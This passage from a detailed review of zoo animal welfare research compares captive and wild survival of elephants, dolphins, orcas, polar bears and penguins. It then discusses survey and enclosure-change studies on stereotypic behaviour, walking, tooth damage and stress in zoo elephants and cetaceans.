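People killed some of the Amboseli elephants by spearing, shooting or poisoning them, or by hitting them with vehicles. In 2008 Clubb and colleagues calculated survival both with these deaths included and with each of these elephants censored on the day it died. Censoring the 142 such deaths among females raised their median life span from 35.9 to 56.0 years.

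In *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, Chris Lewis of Born Free, a charity that campaigns for zoos to stop keeping elephants, points out that Sach and her colleagues included human-caused deaths in their African comparisons. He reports that they did so because many wild populations face serious threats from people. He also gives their estimates of life expectancy in zoos, which range from 30 years for African males to 40 years for Asian females.

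A rough calculation shows how much the decision matters. Life expectancy is a mean, while the 2008 figures are medians. A median can be converted into an approximate mean by assuming that half of a population's deaths are spread evenly between birth and the median age, and the other half evenly between the median age and 70.

| Females in the reference population | Median life span | Approximate mean |
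|---|---|---|
| Amboseli, without human-caused deaths | 56.0 years | 46 years |
| Amboseli, all deaths | 35.9 years | 35 years |
| Myanmar, born in timber camps | 41.7 years | 38 years |

African females in zoos have a life expectancy of between 30 and 40 years, which is about the same as in Amboseli if human-caused deaths are counted and well below it if they are not. The claim that African elephants in zoos now live as long as wild ones therefore depends almost entirely on including those deaths. The claim for Asian females is better supported, because their life expectancy of 40 years in zoos is close to that of females born in timber camps.

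Which deaths to count depends on the question. Every death should count when asking whether an elephant can expect to live longer in a zoo than in present-day Kenya. But a test of whether zoo life itself harms elephants should leave out the deaths from which zoos protect them, because protection from poachers could otherwise hide any harm from living in an enclosure. Even then the comparison is biased in favour of zoos, because they provide regular veterinary care.

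Samburu is a poor choice for the second question. In their draft, Clubb and colleagues cited it as a thriving population that grew by 4.6% a year and lost only 10.5% of its calves in their first five years. According to Lewis, the later research that Sach and her colleagues used describes survival there as significantly lower than in comparable populations. A reference population can change a great deal within a couple of decades.

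Lewis's strongest point is that, in the most recent period, a smaller share of zoo-born calves reached the age of one than in the reference populations, even with human-caused deaths counted. This was true of African females and of Asian elephants of both sexes. Zoo adults must therefore be surviving well enough to offset these early deaths in the overall figures. Lewis also cites a 2021 report by the Elephant Welfare Group, which the UK government had commissioned. The report put the median life span of captive-born elephants in UK zoos below 20 years and their first-year death rate at three times that in the wild.

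He is less convincing when he objects that life expectancy in zoos is far below the greatest ages that wild elephants reach, because the average in any population is well below its maximum. Wild elephants can live to 75 or 80, but few do, and one Asian elephant in Taipei Zoo lived to 86.

Lewis states that ZSL and Species360 paid for the 2026 study. ZSL keeps Asian elephants at Whipsnade Zoo, and zoos make up much of Species360's membership. Born Free has the opposite interest. Neither interest changes the arithmetic, but the researchers could have calculated African elephants' survival both ways, as Clubb and colleagues did, and shown the difference.

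### Dolphins, seals and sea lions

*Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions mirror historical advances* (Tidière et al., 2023) examined records of 8,864 common bottlenose dolphins, harbour seals, California sea lions and polar bears that had lived in zoos and aquariums between 1829 and 2020. Before 1990, between 22% and 51% died in their first year, depending on the species. From 2005 to 2020 the range was 8% to 26%. The true improvement may be greater, because institutions used to leave more early deaths out of their records.

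In the latest period, these animals lived on average 1.65 to 3.55 times as long as their wild counterparts, according to the law firm Duane Morris's discussion of the study. If this is right, it goes against the simple prediction about brain size. Bottlenose dolphins have large brains by any measure and travel long distances in the wild, yet in this study they lived longer in captivity than in the wild, whereas elephants historically did not.

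Deaths had become concentrated at older ages in the other three species, but less so in dolphins, which Tidière and colleagues interpret as room for further improvement. An unusually large share of captive dolphins still die in early or middle adulthood, though the reason is not clear from the records.

As at Amboseli, deaths caused by people complicate the comparison with wild populations. People hunt polar bears and seals, and dolphins drown in fishing nets. Wild marine mammals are also hard to follow from birth to death, so estimates of their life expectancy are less reliable than those for zoo animals.

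The zoo figures cover only institutions that share their records. Species360's *Marine Mammal Longevity Study Reveals Remarkable Advances in Animal Welfare* acknowledges that they reflect average conditions in its member institutions, not a standard that all zoos meet. Most captive cetaceans may live elsewhere. Marino and colleagues count more than 3,500 cetaceans in about 350 facilities worldwide and estimate that only about 2.3% of facilities are accredited. That percentage looks too low, because they also count about 40 facilities with cetaceans in the American accrediting association alone, more than a tenth of the total. Even the higher share would leave most facilities unaccredited, and dolphins in those facilities may have much poorer survival prospects.

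Marino and colleagues still list life span and reproduction among the welfare concerns for captive cetaceans, two years after the survival study appeared. Legislators have used the evidence from both sides. According to Species360, the preliminary results on marine mammals informed decisions in France and Spain. Marino and colleagues describe a 2021 decree that will end whale and dolphin captivity in France.

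Species360 led the study with the University of Southern Denmark, which also sponsored it. Other sponsors included ZSL, Toronto Zoo, Odense Zoo and Mandai Wildlife Group, which runs Singapore's zoo.

### Two views of captive orcas

Two analyses in 2015 disagreed about whether captive orcas survive as well as wild ones. John Jett and Jeffrey Ventre, both former trainers at the SeaWorld marine parks, pooled records of captive orcas from many countries and several decades and found that they survived poorly compared with wild orcas. Todd Robeck of SeaWorld and his colleagues concentrated on SeaWorld's own orcas and concluded that in recent years they had survived about as well as wild ones.

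Both results could be correct. A worldwide history includes early captures, small parks and inexperienced keepers, which lower average survival, while SeaWorld's recent record reflects decades of practice and more money than most parks have. The worldwide history is the better guide to how captivity has affected orcas so far, but SeaWorld's record is more useful for judging what a well-funded park can now achieve. A company's assessment of its own animals still needs independent confirmation.

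Estimates of recent survival are imprecise when there are few animals. Few captive orcas have grown old, so researchers often estimate life expectancy by assuming a constant death rate and dividing the number of animals by the average number of deaths per year. If one of North America's 18 captive orcas dies every two years, their life expectancy is 18 ÷ 0.5, or 36 years. If one dies every three years, it is 54 years. A single death can therefore change the estimate by more than a decade. The assumption of a constant rate also fails in old age, when deaths become more frequent.

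The choice of reference population also matters here. Biologists know the most about the resident orcas off the Pacific coast of North America, but one of these populations, the southern residents, is endangered, so matching its survival is a low standard for captive orcas.

### Polar bears and big cats

Tidière and colleagues found that polar bears live longer in zoos than in the wild, and that zoo females in particular now often reach old age. Judged by adult survival, polar bears do well in zoos, even though their pacing suggests that they are among the carnivores worst suited to living there.

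These findings are compatible, because pacing may be a sign of frustration without shortening a polar bear's life. A bear in a zoo cannot starve when the sea ice melts early, and a vet treats its infections. A low death rate among adults is therefore weak evidence against the home-range hypothesis, which is about how animals feel and behave in captivity.

The figures for polar bear cubs are harder to reconcile. Bandeli and colleagues calculated that 51.7% of cubs born in zoos between 2010 and 2019 died in their first year. Tidière and colleagues report no first-year death rate above 26% between 2005 and 2020 for any of their four species, which include polar bears. The periods overlap, so the two groups must have counted differently. Polar bears give birth in closed dens, and the figures may differ because some records include cubs that died within hours while others do not. Until someone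 compares the two sets of records, the claim that zoo cubs now survive well remains uncertain.

Big cats provide a broader test because several of them also have large ranges. Nielsen, Mastromonaco and Roy (2026) studied *Panthera* (lions, tigers, leopards, jaguars and snow leopards) and conclude that their results counter claims that these cats live in poor conditions in accredited zoos. The results may well rule out neglect severe enough to kill, but a tiger can pace for hours a day and still reach old age, and survival records don't record pacing.

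Survival has also improved in many species that critics of zoos worry about less. Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues (2026), in *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos*, attribute the longer lives of many zoo animals to better husbandry, and warn that the resulting older populations threaten the breeding on which conservation depends. Elephants and polar bears may be living longer for the same reasons as other species, such as better diets and medicine, and not because zoos have found a substitute for the space these animals use in the wild.

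### Longer lives and faster ageing

Great apes usually live longer in zoos than in the wild, but many zoo apes are overweight. *Global Data From Great Ape Zoo Populations Confirm a High Prevalence* (2026) argues that zoos should now focus less on extending apes' lives and more on keeping them healthy as they age. Life expectancy does not measure how many years apes spend ill.

*Lifestyle change accelerates epigenetic ageing in King penguins* (2026) measured this gap between survival and health more directly by comparing 305 penguins in zoos with 1,895 in the wild. The median age at death in zoos was 20.7 years for males and 20.8 for females, compared with 13.5 for both sexes in the wild. At any given age, a zoo penguin's risk of dying was 46% of a wild penguin's.

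The researchers also estimated how fast the birds' bodies were ageing. Chemical tags on an animal's DNA change fairly regularly with age, so a statistical model of these changes, called an epigenetic clock, can estimate the animal's biological age from a DNA sample. Zoo penguins were biologically older than wild penguins of the same age in years.

Zoo penguins can age faster than wild penguins and still live longer, because wild penguins mostly die from outside causes, especially predators and starvation at sea. Removing those dangers adds more years than faster ageing takes away. The University of Hamburg's *Well-fed penguins live longer but age faster* (2026) compares this with modern humans, who also have plenty of food and good medical care.

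Part of the difference could come from which birds survive. Predators and hunger may kill the frailest wild penguins early, leaving the healthiest to grow old, while zoos keep frail birds alive. The researchers considered this possibility, which they call selective disappearance.

Zoo penguins eat more regularly than wild ones, swim much shorter distances and never have to fast for as long. Any of these differences could affect the clock, so the penguin results do not show that confinement speeds up ageing. A high biological age also does not mean that a bird is unhappy. But a zoo population could outlive its wild reference population by seven years while its members aged faster, and a table of life spans would not show the faster ageing.

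## Surveys of elephants and cetaceans across zoos and aquariums

Survival records show how long elephants and dolphins live in captivity, but not how they spend their days or which features of their housing matter. To find out, researchers observe many animals of one species, or of a few similar species, in zoos that keep them differently. They then use regression to test whether behaviour and health vary with enclosure size, companions and care.

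The largest project of this kind on elephants covered 255 animals at 68 accredited North American zoos. Meehan, Mench and colleagues (2016) bring its results together in *Determining Connections between the Daily Lives of Zoo Elephants and Their Welfare*. They call the approach epidemiological because, like research on the causes of disease, it looks for patterns in a population without experimenting on it.

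### What a survey of one species can separate

Researchers who compare species have trouble separating the effect of an animal's nature from the effect of its housing. Surveying a single species largely avoids this problem because its members have similar brains and the same evolutionary history, so neither can explain why, for example, one African elephant sways more than another.

For the same reason, such a survey cannot test whether wide-ranging species do worse than others, but it can test one explanation for why they might. If wide-ranging animals suffer because their enclosures are small, elephants with more room should do better.

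The results are still correlations. An elephant may sway because it lives alone, or keepers may have separated it because it attacks other elephants, and a harsh early life could have caused both the attacks and the swaying. Regression can adjust only for factors that researchers measured.

A survey also cannot show the effect of conditions that no zoo provides. If elephants benefited from extra space only once they had more than a square kilometre, for example, a survey of enclosures a hundredth of that size would not detect the benefit, even if it were large.

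### Stereotypic behaviour in zoo elephants

Greco, Meehan and colleagues (2016), in *The Days and Nights of Zoo Elephants*, studied 47 African and 42 Asian elephants at 39 of these zoos. The team included Georgia Mason, who had worked on the carnivore comparisons. Zoo staff filmed each elephant for about 12 hours in winter and 12 in summer, at times when keepers were not working with it. One observer also watched 32 of the elephants at night with night-vision equipment. The researchers recorded what each elephant was doing at five-minute intervals.

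Stereotypic behaviour took up 15.5% of the elephants' active time by day and 24.8% at night, more than any other activity except feeding. The difference is smaller as a share of all observations, roughly 12% by day and 15% at night, because the elephants were active in about 80% of daytime observations and 60% of night-time ones.

During the day, 85% of the elephants showed some stereotypic behaviour. Asian elephants spent an average of 21.4% of their active time on it and African elephants 8.5%, while the worst-affected elephant spent 68%.

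More than 90% of the behaviour consisted of movements such as swaying and rocking on the spot. Carnivores that seem to suffer from confinement mostly walk or swim a route, so if elephants mainly missed travelling, one might expect them to pace too. But many older elephants spent years chained in circuses or working camps, where they could not have paced, and they may have kept a habit they formed there.

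Greco and colleagues tested 41 features of the elephants' lives by day and 22 at night, and kept those that still predicted stereotypic behaviour when combined with others. The table shows how much the predicted rate changes with each feature when the others in the model stay the same.

| Feature | Rate by day | Rate at night |
|---|---|---|
| Asian rather than African | 4.1 times as high | 8.0 times as high |
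| Each transfer between zoos | 17.5% higher | 11.5% higher |
| 10 percentage points more time alone | 9% higher | not in final model |
| 10 points more time with elephants aged seven or under | 15% lower | too few cases to test |
| 10 points more time in activities led by keepers | 11% lower | not tested |
| One more elephant in the average group | not in final model | 25% lower |
| 10 points more time with a choice of indoors or outdoors | not in final model | 12% lower |
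| Amount of space | not in final model | not in final model |

These effects multiply. The elephants had moved between zoos about three times on average, and some had moved ten times. According to the model, an elephant with ten transfers would have about five times the daytime rate of one that had never moved. An elephant that was always alone would have about two and a half times the rate of one that never was.

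The link with transfers fits the higher death rates of transferred Asian elephants in Europe, but zoos may also be more willing to move elephants that already have problems.

The night-time results are less reliable than the daytime ones because the researchers searched through 22 features using data from only 32 elephants. Such a search tends to pick out some features by chance, and two of the night-time results had p-values between 0.03 and 0.04.

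The survey also offers evidence on whether frustration or impaired development causes stereotypic behaviour. Greco and colleagues expected elephants born in captivity to be worse affected, as the developmental explanation predicts, but found no difference between them and imported elephants. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because only about one in six of the elephants had been born in captivity, and some of the imported ones may have been born in working camps rather than in the wild.

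### Why space dropped out of the models

The researchers measured an elephant's space as the average size of the areas it used, weighted by the time it spent in each. An elephant that spends 10 hours a day in a 4,000 m² yard and 14 hours in a 200 m² barn has an average of about 1,780 m². This is a better measure than total exhibit size because zoos often divide exhibits and bring elephants indoors for the night.

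When space was tested alone, more space was associated with less stereotypic behaviour by day (p < 0.001) and at night (p = 0.012). Adding space did not improve the predictions of models that already included social life and the other features in the table.

A zoo needs a large exhibit to keep a large group, so space may help elephants by allowing them to live with others. If it does, a model that holds company constant removes part of the real benefit of space. Its results therefore would not show that space only seemed to matter because zoos with large exhibits also keep larger groups. Greco and colleagues make a similar point when they warn against neglecting space in future studies.

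The regression does not distinguish between these interpretations, but it suggests that a zoo with a fixed amount of land would do more for a solitary elephant by ending its isolation than by enlarging its yard.

### How far zoo elephants walk

People who want larger elephant exhibits often argue that elephants need to walk long distances. Holdgate, Meehan and colleagues (2016), in *Walking Behavior of Zoo Elephants*, fitted adult females with leather anklets holding satellite trackers and recorded their positions every five seconds. After discarding incomplete records, they had 259 days of data from 56 elephants at 30 zoos.

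The elephants walked an average of 5.3 km a day, with almost no difference between African and Asian elephants. Individuals ranged from 1.2 to 17.3 km. Wild elephants usually walk 5–10 km a day when conditions are not extreme, so the zoo average is at the low end of that range. The average may overstate how far zoo elephants generally walk, because the researchers used only days when an elephant could go outdoors for at least 20 hours.

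Feeding had one of the clearest links with walking. Elephants whose keepers fed them at unpredictable times walked 1.3 km a day more than elephants on a fixed schedule, and those fed in more varied ways also walked further. Elephants that spent time in more social groups walked more, by about 0.4 km a day for each additional group. Older elephants walked less, by about 90 m a day for each year of age.

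In the final model, elephants with more space at night walked less. Holdgate and colleagues call this effect small, but it amounts to about half a kilometre less walking for every extra 1,000 m², and night-time space varied by more than 10,000 m² between elephants. When they tested night-time space alone, elephants with more of it tended to walk more. A reversal like this often means that the predictors overlap too much for the model to separate their effects, so the result does not show that space discourages walking.

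Walking further was not associated with healthier feet or joints, a healthier weight or less stereotypic behaviour. The analysis of stereotypic behaviour included only 33 elephants. After adjustment for species, each extra kilometre was associated with a 3% lower rate of this behaviour, but the confidence interval ran from 18% lower to 14% higher, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

Different elephants may also walk for different reasons. Holdgate and colleagues mention that unpredictable feeding might encourage an elephant to explore, or might make it restless because it never knows when food will come. A high daily distance is therefore a poor target for a zoo.

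These findings agree with the carnivore research, in which daily travel distance did not predict pacing. They also show that daily distance is a poor measure of ranging, since a zoo elephant could walk as far each day as a wild one without ever reaching a new place. The elephants in the study had an average of about 2,500 m² of space, equal to a square with sides of 50 m. An elephant would have to walk around the edge of that square 26 times to cover 5.3 km.

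The largest average space for any elephant studied was about 10,600 m², roughly one hectare. Holdgate and colleagues acknowledge that elephants might walk more in exhibits larger than any in the study.

### Space compared with company and care

Meehan and colleagues compared the results for all the welfare measures in the project. Of more than 50 features the researchers had tested, 18 were linked to at least one measure.

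| Welfare measure | Space | Social life | Care and design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypic behaviour | no link in final models | less with company, more with isolation | less with keeper-led activities and a choice of indoors or outdoors |
| Lying down to rest | more in African elephants with larger outdoor areas at night | no link reported | less on hard floors in African elephants, more on soft floors in Asian elephants |
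| Foot problems | slightly more with more space | no link reported | more on hard floors and with a choice of indoors or outdoors |
| Excess weight | no link | no link reported | less with unpredictable feeding and long walks led by keepers |
| Reproductive disorders in females | no link | more in African elephants that move between several groups | less with varied enrichment |

Meehan and colleagues conclude that exhibit size is secondary, at least within the range found in North American zoos. The ground surface matters more than the area for elephants' feet and joints. Time on concrete or stone was the strongest risk factor for joint problems and the second strongest, after age, for foot problems.

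Some zoo conditions seem to help elephants in one way and harm them in another. Elephants that could choose between indoors and outdoors swayed less at night but had more foot problems. Company seems to help most when the group is stable. Elephants that moved between several social groups walked further, but the African females among them were also more likely to have high levels of prolactin, a hormone that can rise under stress.

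Varied enrichment was associated with healthier reproductive cycles in elephants but did not predict stereotypic behaviour. Greco and colleagues suggest that their measure was too crude, because it described each zoo's enrichment programme rather than how individual elephants used it.

### Elephants in Thai tourist camps

Elephants in Thailand provide a useful check because their conditions are very different from those in American zoos. Many carry tourists by day and are chained at night. Brown, Bansiddhi and colleagues (2020), in *Commonalities in Management and Husbandry Factors Important for Health and Welfare*, compared Asian elephants in North American zoos with those in camps in northern Thailand. They collected data on 627 elephants at 33 camps and examined 122 of them more closely.

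Stereotypic behaviour is the weakest part of the comparison. About a quarter of the Thai elephants showed it according to their mahouts, the people who handle them. Brown and colleagues think this is too low, because some mahouts may not recognise the behaviour and elephants may do it less when mahouts are present. They compare it with a figure of nearly a quarter of Asian elephants in North America by day. But that figure appears to be the share of active time spent on the behaviour, which Greco and colleagues reported as 21.4%, not a share of animals. In that study, 41 of the 42 Asian elephants showed stereotypic behaviour by day. No one tested which conditions in Thailand made it more likely.

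Stress hormones provide better evidence. The researchers measured the breakdown products of these hormones in dung collected twice a month for a year. In North America, levels were higher in elephants that lived alone, and lower in those with more exercise, more enrichment and a choice between indoors and outdoors. In Thailand, levels were lower in elephants that could move freely and socialise while resting, and in those that spent the night on chains in the forest instead of in more artificial surroundings.

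Elephants that gave rides also had lower levels than elephants that did not. The highest levels were at a camp where visitors only watched and fed the elephants, which mostly stood in one place eating treats. This suggests that ending rides without giving elephants something else to do can leave them worse off. It does not show that giving rides is good for elephants, because camps may choose their healthiest animals for the work, and a quarter of the elephants had wounds that the researchers linked to the hooks used to control them.

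Elephants in Thailand had an average hormone level less than half that of elephants in North America. But the laboratories had prepared the samples differently, so the comparison is weak evidence of which elephants were under more stress.

In both places, about two-thirds of the elephants had foot problems, usually minor, and hard ground seemed to make them worse. Most of the elephants were also overweight, and those that exercised more tended to have a healthier weight.

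The Thai results therefore support the importance of company, exercise and freedom of movement, but they are not a test of how much space an elephant needs. Brown and colleagues conclude that the quality of space matters more than the quantity, though they base this mainly on the North American models, in which the effects of space are hard to separate from those of company.

### Dolphins in accredited aquariums

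The Cetacean Welfare Study, modelled on the elephant project, collected data at 43 accredited zoos and aquariums in seven countries in 2018 and 2019. *Towards understanding the welfare of cetaceans in accredited zoos and aquariums* (Lauderdale, Mellen and colleagues, 2021) summarises its results. The study gathered health data on four species but tested the effects of housing and care only in bottlenose dolphins.

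Observers recorded the dolphins' behaviour, and electronic tags measured their movement. For *Habitat characteristics and animal management factors associated with habitat use*, 60 dolphins at 31 facilities wore a tag one day a week during two five-week periods.

Fourteen of the 31 significant links between the dolphins' conditions and their behaviour involved enrichment. Dolphins that received new enrichment more often were generally more active, swam further and spent more time in active groups. Dolphins with access to more pools and those that keepers rotated between groups showed more varied behaviour. The volume of water available by day was only very weakly linked to behaviour.

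About 42% of the dolphins lived in enclosures connected to the sea. On the measures the researchers tested, these dolphins differed from those in pools only in spending less time in the top third of the water. This counts against the idea that a more natural setting is enough to transform a dolphin's behaviour, although dolphins in sea enclosures are still confined and fed by keepers.

It is also unclear how well these measures reflect welfare. Lauderdale and colleagues treat varied behaviour as a likely sign that a dolphin is doing well, but acknowledge that nobody has validated this measure for any species. Swimming further is ambiguous too, since a dolphin that circles its pool all day also covers a long distance.

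Dolphins with the most diverse enrichment did more route-tracing. Lauderdale and colleagues suggest that staff may have given more kinds of enrichment to dolphins that were already route-tracing. This is plausible, but cause and effect could be reversed in the favourable results too, because staff may offer new toys more often to dolphins that respond to them.

Route-tracing was rare in the study but did occur, so Marino and colleagues were wrong to write in their 2025 update that there was none.

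### Whether the pools differ enough to show an effect

Marino and colleagues have a stronger objection to the conclusion that habitat size matters little. In the survey of the facilities, *Environmental enrichment, training, and habitat characteristics of common bottlenose dolphins* (Lauderdale, Walsh and colleagues, 2021), the enclosures were on average 41 m long and up to 7.7 m deep, and the longest was about 13 times as long as the shortest. Wild bottlenose dolphins have home ranges of 20 to 344 km². A square pool with sides of 41 m would cover about 1,700 m², so even the smallest of those ranges is nearly 12,000 times as large.

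Marino et al. call this a possible floor effect. If every pool is far too small for a dolphin, differences between pools might not matter to it. Meehan et al. and Holdgate et al. acknowledge a similar limit on their findings about elephants.

The objection shows that the survey cannot rule out a benefit from much larger enclosures, but it is not evidence that such a benefit exists. A dolphin may not need 20 km² if it can find food, company and stimulation in a smaller area. Some early studies found more stereotypic or aggressive behaviour in unusually small pools, so enclosure size may matter below some minimum, even if it makes little difference among modern accredited facilities.

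The tagged dolphins swam an average of 2.3 km an hour by day, slightly faster than wild dolphins off the Pacific coast of the United States. At that rate a dolphin would cover about 28 km in 12 hours, or nearly 700 lengths of an average enclosure. Like zoo elephants, captive dolphins can travel long distances within a small enclosure. The researchers did not track the dolphins at night, when captive dolphins, unlike wild ones, are less active.

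### Tooth damage in captive orcas

Nobody has done a similar survey of orcas. Their pools are larger than most dolphin pools, but orcas are also much larger animals. Marino and colleagues report that pools at SeaWorld average about 26 m by 16 m, while an adult male can be 9 m long. One of the largest orca pools, at the Port of Nagoya Public Aquarium in Japan, measures 60 m by 30 m. Wild orcas can travel as far as 225 km in a day.

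The evidence on worn and broken teeth in captive orcas is better. In *Tooth damage in captive orcas (Orcinus orca)*, Jett, Visser and colleagues (2017) examined photographs of the teeth of 29 orcas owned by one American theme park company. They scored each tooth for wear and recorded fractures, missing teeth and drilled holes.

According to the University of Otago, where one of the researchers worked, 45% of the orcas had moderate wear on the crowns of their lower teeth, and another 24% had major to extreme wear. The damage began early in life. More than 60% of the second and third lower teeth showed signs of drilling, which vets do after wear or a fracture has exposed the soft pulp inside a tooth.

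The photographs do not show how the teeth were damaged, but the researchers concluded that biting on tank surfaces and aggression between orcas had probably contributed. Some wild orcas also have badly worn teeth. Jett and colleagues mention the offshore orcas of the Pacific and some in the North Atlantic, whose wear other researchers have attributed to sucking in their prey. But mammal-eating orcas in the Pacific do not have such wear, so it is not inevitable in orcas.

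Feeding is an unlikely explanation in captivity, because keepers throw thawed fish directly into the orcas' mouths. Biting on tank surfaces is therefore the most plausible main cause. The study cannot show whether the orcas bite because they lack space, company or something to do.

Loro Parque, a Spanish zoo with orcas, published a *Response to the publication in The Journal of Oral Biology* that begins by questioning the researchers' backgrounds. Two were former SeaWorld trainers, and another campaigns for the release of captive orcas. Their backgrounds are a reason to want an independent examination of the teeth, but they do not explain the damage.

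### The dispute over chronic stress

In *The harmful effects of captivity and chronic stress on the well-being of orcas*, Marino, Rose and colleagues (2020) argued that captivity cannot meet the needs of orcas, which are intelligent, social and wide-ranging. In their account, tank conditions repeatedly activate an orca's hormonal stress response, which over time weakens its health and shortens its life.

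Within months, five researchers replied in *Bias and Misrepresentation of Science Undermines Productive Discourse on Animal Welfare Policy* (Jaakkola, Bruck and colleagues, 2020). They disagree about whether people should keep orcas, but agree that the 2020 review did not support its conclusions. They accept that prolonged stress can damage health, but object that the review cited no measurements of stress hormones in captive orcas, and so provided no evidence that stress was damaging these animals' health.

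They also point out that several studies have found baseline cortisol to be no higher in captive bottlenose dolphins than in wild ones. This is a fair reply to a claim about hormones, but it does not show that the dolphins are well. In Thailand, the elephants that showed stereotypic behaviour had lower stress hormone levels than those that did not.

The two sides also disagree about space. Marino and colleagues relied partly on the 2003 carnivore study, but Jaakkola and colleagues doubt that its results apply to orcas, which belong to a different order of mammals and live in a very different environment. They could also have objected that the study's link between ranging and infant deaths had already failed to replicate.

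Jaakkola and colleagues' other argument about carnivores is weaker. They write that orcas get plenty of exercise in training sessions, while zoos have no comparable programme for carnivores on land. But the carnivore comparisons suggest that exercise may not be what wide-ranging animals lack. Training could still help for other reasons. They cite a survey of polar bears across several zoos, in which bears that received training and more enrichment paced less.

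Jaakkola and colleagues also object to the assumption that an animal needs to do in captivity whatever it does in the wild. Marino and colleagues cited the animal welfare scientist Marian Dawkins to support the claim that confinement causes chronic stress in wide-ranging mammals. According to Jaakkola and colleagues, Dawkins never discusses chronic stress in the cited article and warns against this very inference. A wild orca may travel 100 km to find salmon and have no wish to travel when someone provides the fish. To show that travel is a behavioural need, researchers would have to find that a well-fed orca still works for the chance to travel.

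The evidence on illness has a similar gap. Marino and colleagues listed captive orcas that had died of infections such as pneumonia, but did not compare the rate of such deaths with that in wild orcas. That would be difficult because scientists seldom recover the bodies of wild orcas. Marino and colleagues added in 2025 that aquariums routinely withhold medical records and reports on causes of death, so some of the missing evidence may exist but be unavailable to outside researchers.

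Jaakkola and colleagues are right that nobody has demonstrated chronic stress in captive orcas as a group. But they do not discuss tooth damage, which is more direct evidence of a problem than brain anatomy or the size of an orca's range. The damage is common, is most likely caused by repetitive biting, and is probably painful once it reaches the pulp. An orca could therefore have poor welfare even if its stress hormones were normal.

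Jaakkola and colleagues write that the best evidence on space would come from studies of how the size, quality and management of orcas' own housing affect their welfare. Such studies would be hard to do, because too few captive orcas live in clearly different conditions for a regression to separate the effect of pool size from those of company and care.

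## What happens when enclosures are enlarged or changed

When a zoo rebuilds an enclosure, researchers can compare the same animals before and after. Differences in species or early life therefore cannot explain the result, as they might in a survey of different animals in different places. But zoos seldom change one thing at a time. A new enclosure usually brings more space, more cover and new ways of feeding, and sometimes new companions. Most of these studies also involve very few animals.

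### Elephants at Oregon and Whipsnade

The Oregon Zoo in Portland finished moving its Asian elephants to a habitat about four times the size of the old one in December 2015. In *Supporting Zoo Asian Elephant (Elephas maximus) Welfare and Herd Dynamics*, Glaeser, Shepherdson and colleagues (2021) followed five of them for four years, including the first year in the new habitat. They report that two adult females walked an average of about 16 km a day after the move, based on six or seven summer days of measurements for each. These two were the only elephants with comparable measurements from both habitats.

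| | Old habitat | New habitat |
|---|---|---|
| Female 1, distance per day | 7.6 km | 15.4 km |
| Female 2, distance per day | 17.3 km | 17.6 km |
| Female 1, time spent pacing | under 5% | under 5% |
| Female 2, time spent pacing | 11% | 3% |

The elephant that doubled her walking did not pace significantly less, and the one that paced much less walked hardly any further. This is hard to explain if elephants pace because they need exercise. In the old yards, Female 2 already walked more than twice as far as wild Asian elephants in Myanmar, which walk 1.3 to 7.3 km a day. However, trackers in the wild record positions less often and so miss some of the distance.

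The other three elephants paced very little or not at all in either habitat. For the two females that did pace, pacing fell from an average of 7.9% of observations to 4.0%. The extra space may have helped, but the zoo had also installed timed feeders, hanging nets and food puzzles, and built hills that kept the elephants from seeing the whole habitat at once. Time spent at feeding devices rose from 3.8% to 24.5%. The elephants could also go outdoors for more than 20 hours a day in every month except January, and could choose their companions more freely.

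Some of the improvement came before the move. Female 1's repetitive behaviour fell from 8% to 3% in the old yards, while builders were at work nearby. Glaeser and colleagues suggest that she was spending more time with a young calf. That would fit the survey of North American zoos, in which elephants that spent more time with young ones showed less stereotypic behaviour.

In four of the five elephants, stress hormone levels were lower in the new habitat than during construction. They stayed high in Female 2, the elephant whose pacing had fallen most. The researchers think courtship by the young male may have kept her levels up.

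*Longitudinal Improvements in Zoo-Housed Elephant Welfare* (Finch, Sach and colleagues, 2020) reports observations of eight Asian elephants at Whipsnade Zoo in England between August 2018 and February 2019, after the zoo had built new housing and changed its routines. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because the paper compares these elephants with a 2008 report on 77 elephants in 13 British zoos. Three of the eight showed no stereotypic behaviour, and the other five showed less than the 2008 average for Asian elephants. Adult females spent 70% of the day feeding, compared with 45% in the older report.

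The 2008 report included the adults at Whipsnade, but Finch and colleagues compared them with the national average rather than with the same animals' earlier records. The comparison would give the same result if these elephants had always swayed and paced less than other British elephants. Comparing seasons would be a better test, because one group had a 13,000 m² paddock in summer and 1,500 m² in winter, but the study does not compare stereotypic behaviour between the two.

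### Attempts to separate size from complexity

Scott and LaDue (2019), in *The behavioral effects of exhibit size versus complexity in African elephants*, used a new exhibit at the Dallas Zoo to compare the behaviour of two females in a simple yard of 630 m², a complex yard of 1,520 m² and a complex yard of 15,000 m². The elephants were more active and foraged more in both complex yards than in the simple one, but their stereotypic behaviour was lower only in the largest yard.

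Scott and LaDue conclude that zoos with little land can improve elephants' lives by making small yards more complex. Their results support this for activity and foraging but not for stereotypic behaviour. The comparison had no large, simple yard, so it cannot show whether space alone would have helped. With only two elephants in the study, one animal's habits could account for much of the result.

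*Examination of enrichment using space and food for African elephants* (Hacker, Miller and Schulte, 2018) describes an experiment that varied space and food separately for a herd of 13 at the San Diego Zoo Safari Park. The elephants had access to either one yard or two of about equal size, which together covered 2.23 hectares. When both yards were open, the researchers either put all the food in one or spread the same amount across both. Each trial lasted 22 hours, and eight elephants wore satellite trackers.

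| Space | Food | Average distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| One yard | in that yard | 7.96 km |
| Two yards | in one yard | 9.45 km |
| Two yards | in both yards | 9.77 km |

Opening the second yard added about 1.5 km to the distance the elephants walked, and spreading out the food added only another 0.3 km. Distance varied significantly across the three arrangements, but no two differed significantly from each other, and the elephants' behaviour changed little. Extra space alone may make elephants walk more, but the trial is weak evidence about welfare because both yards were familiar and no arrangement lasted longer than a day.

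Changing the food alone may not be enough either. *Increasing browse and social complexity can improve zoo elephant welfare* followed a group of elephants for 23 months. Extra browse (leafy branches) gave them more opportunity to forage but did not clearly reduce their repetitive behaviour. Company may matter more for some elephants. *Impact of a new exhibit on stereotypic behavior* (Schiffmann and Clauss, 2019) reports that an elderly African elephant swayed much less after moving to a new exhibit, where she also had constant company and more freedom.

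### Tigers, lions and sun bears

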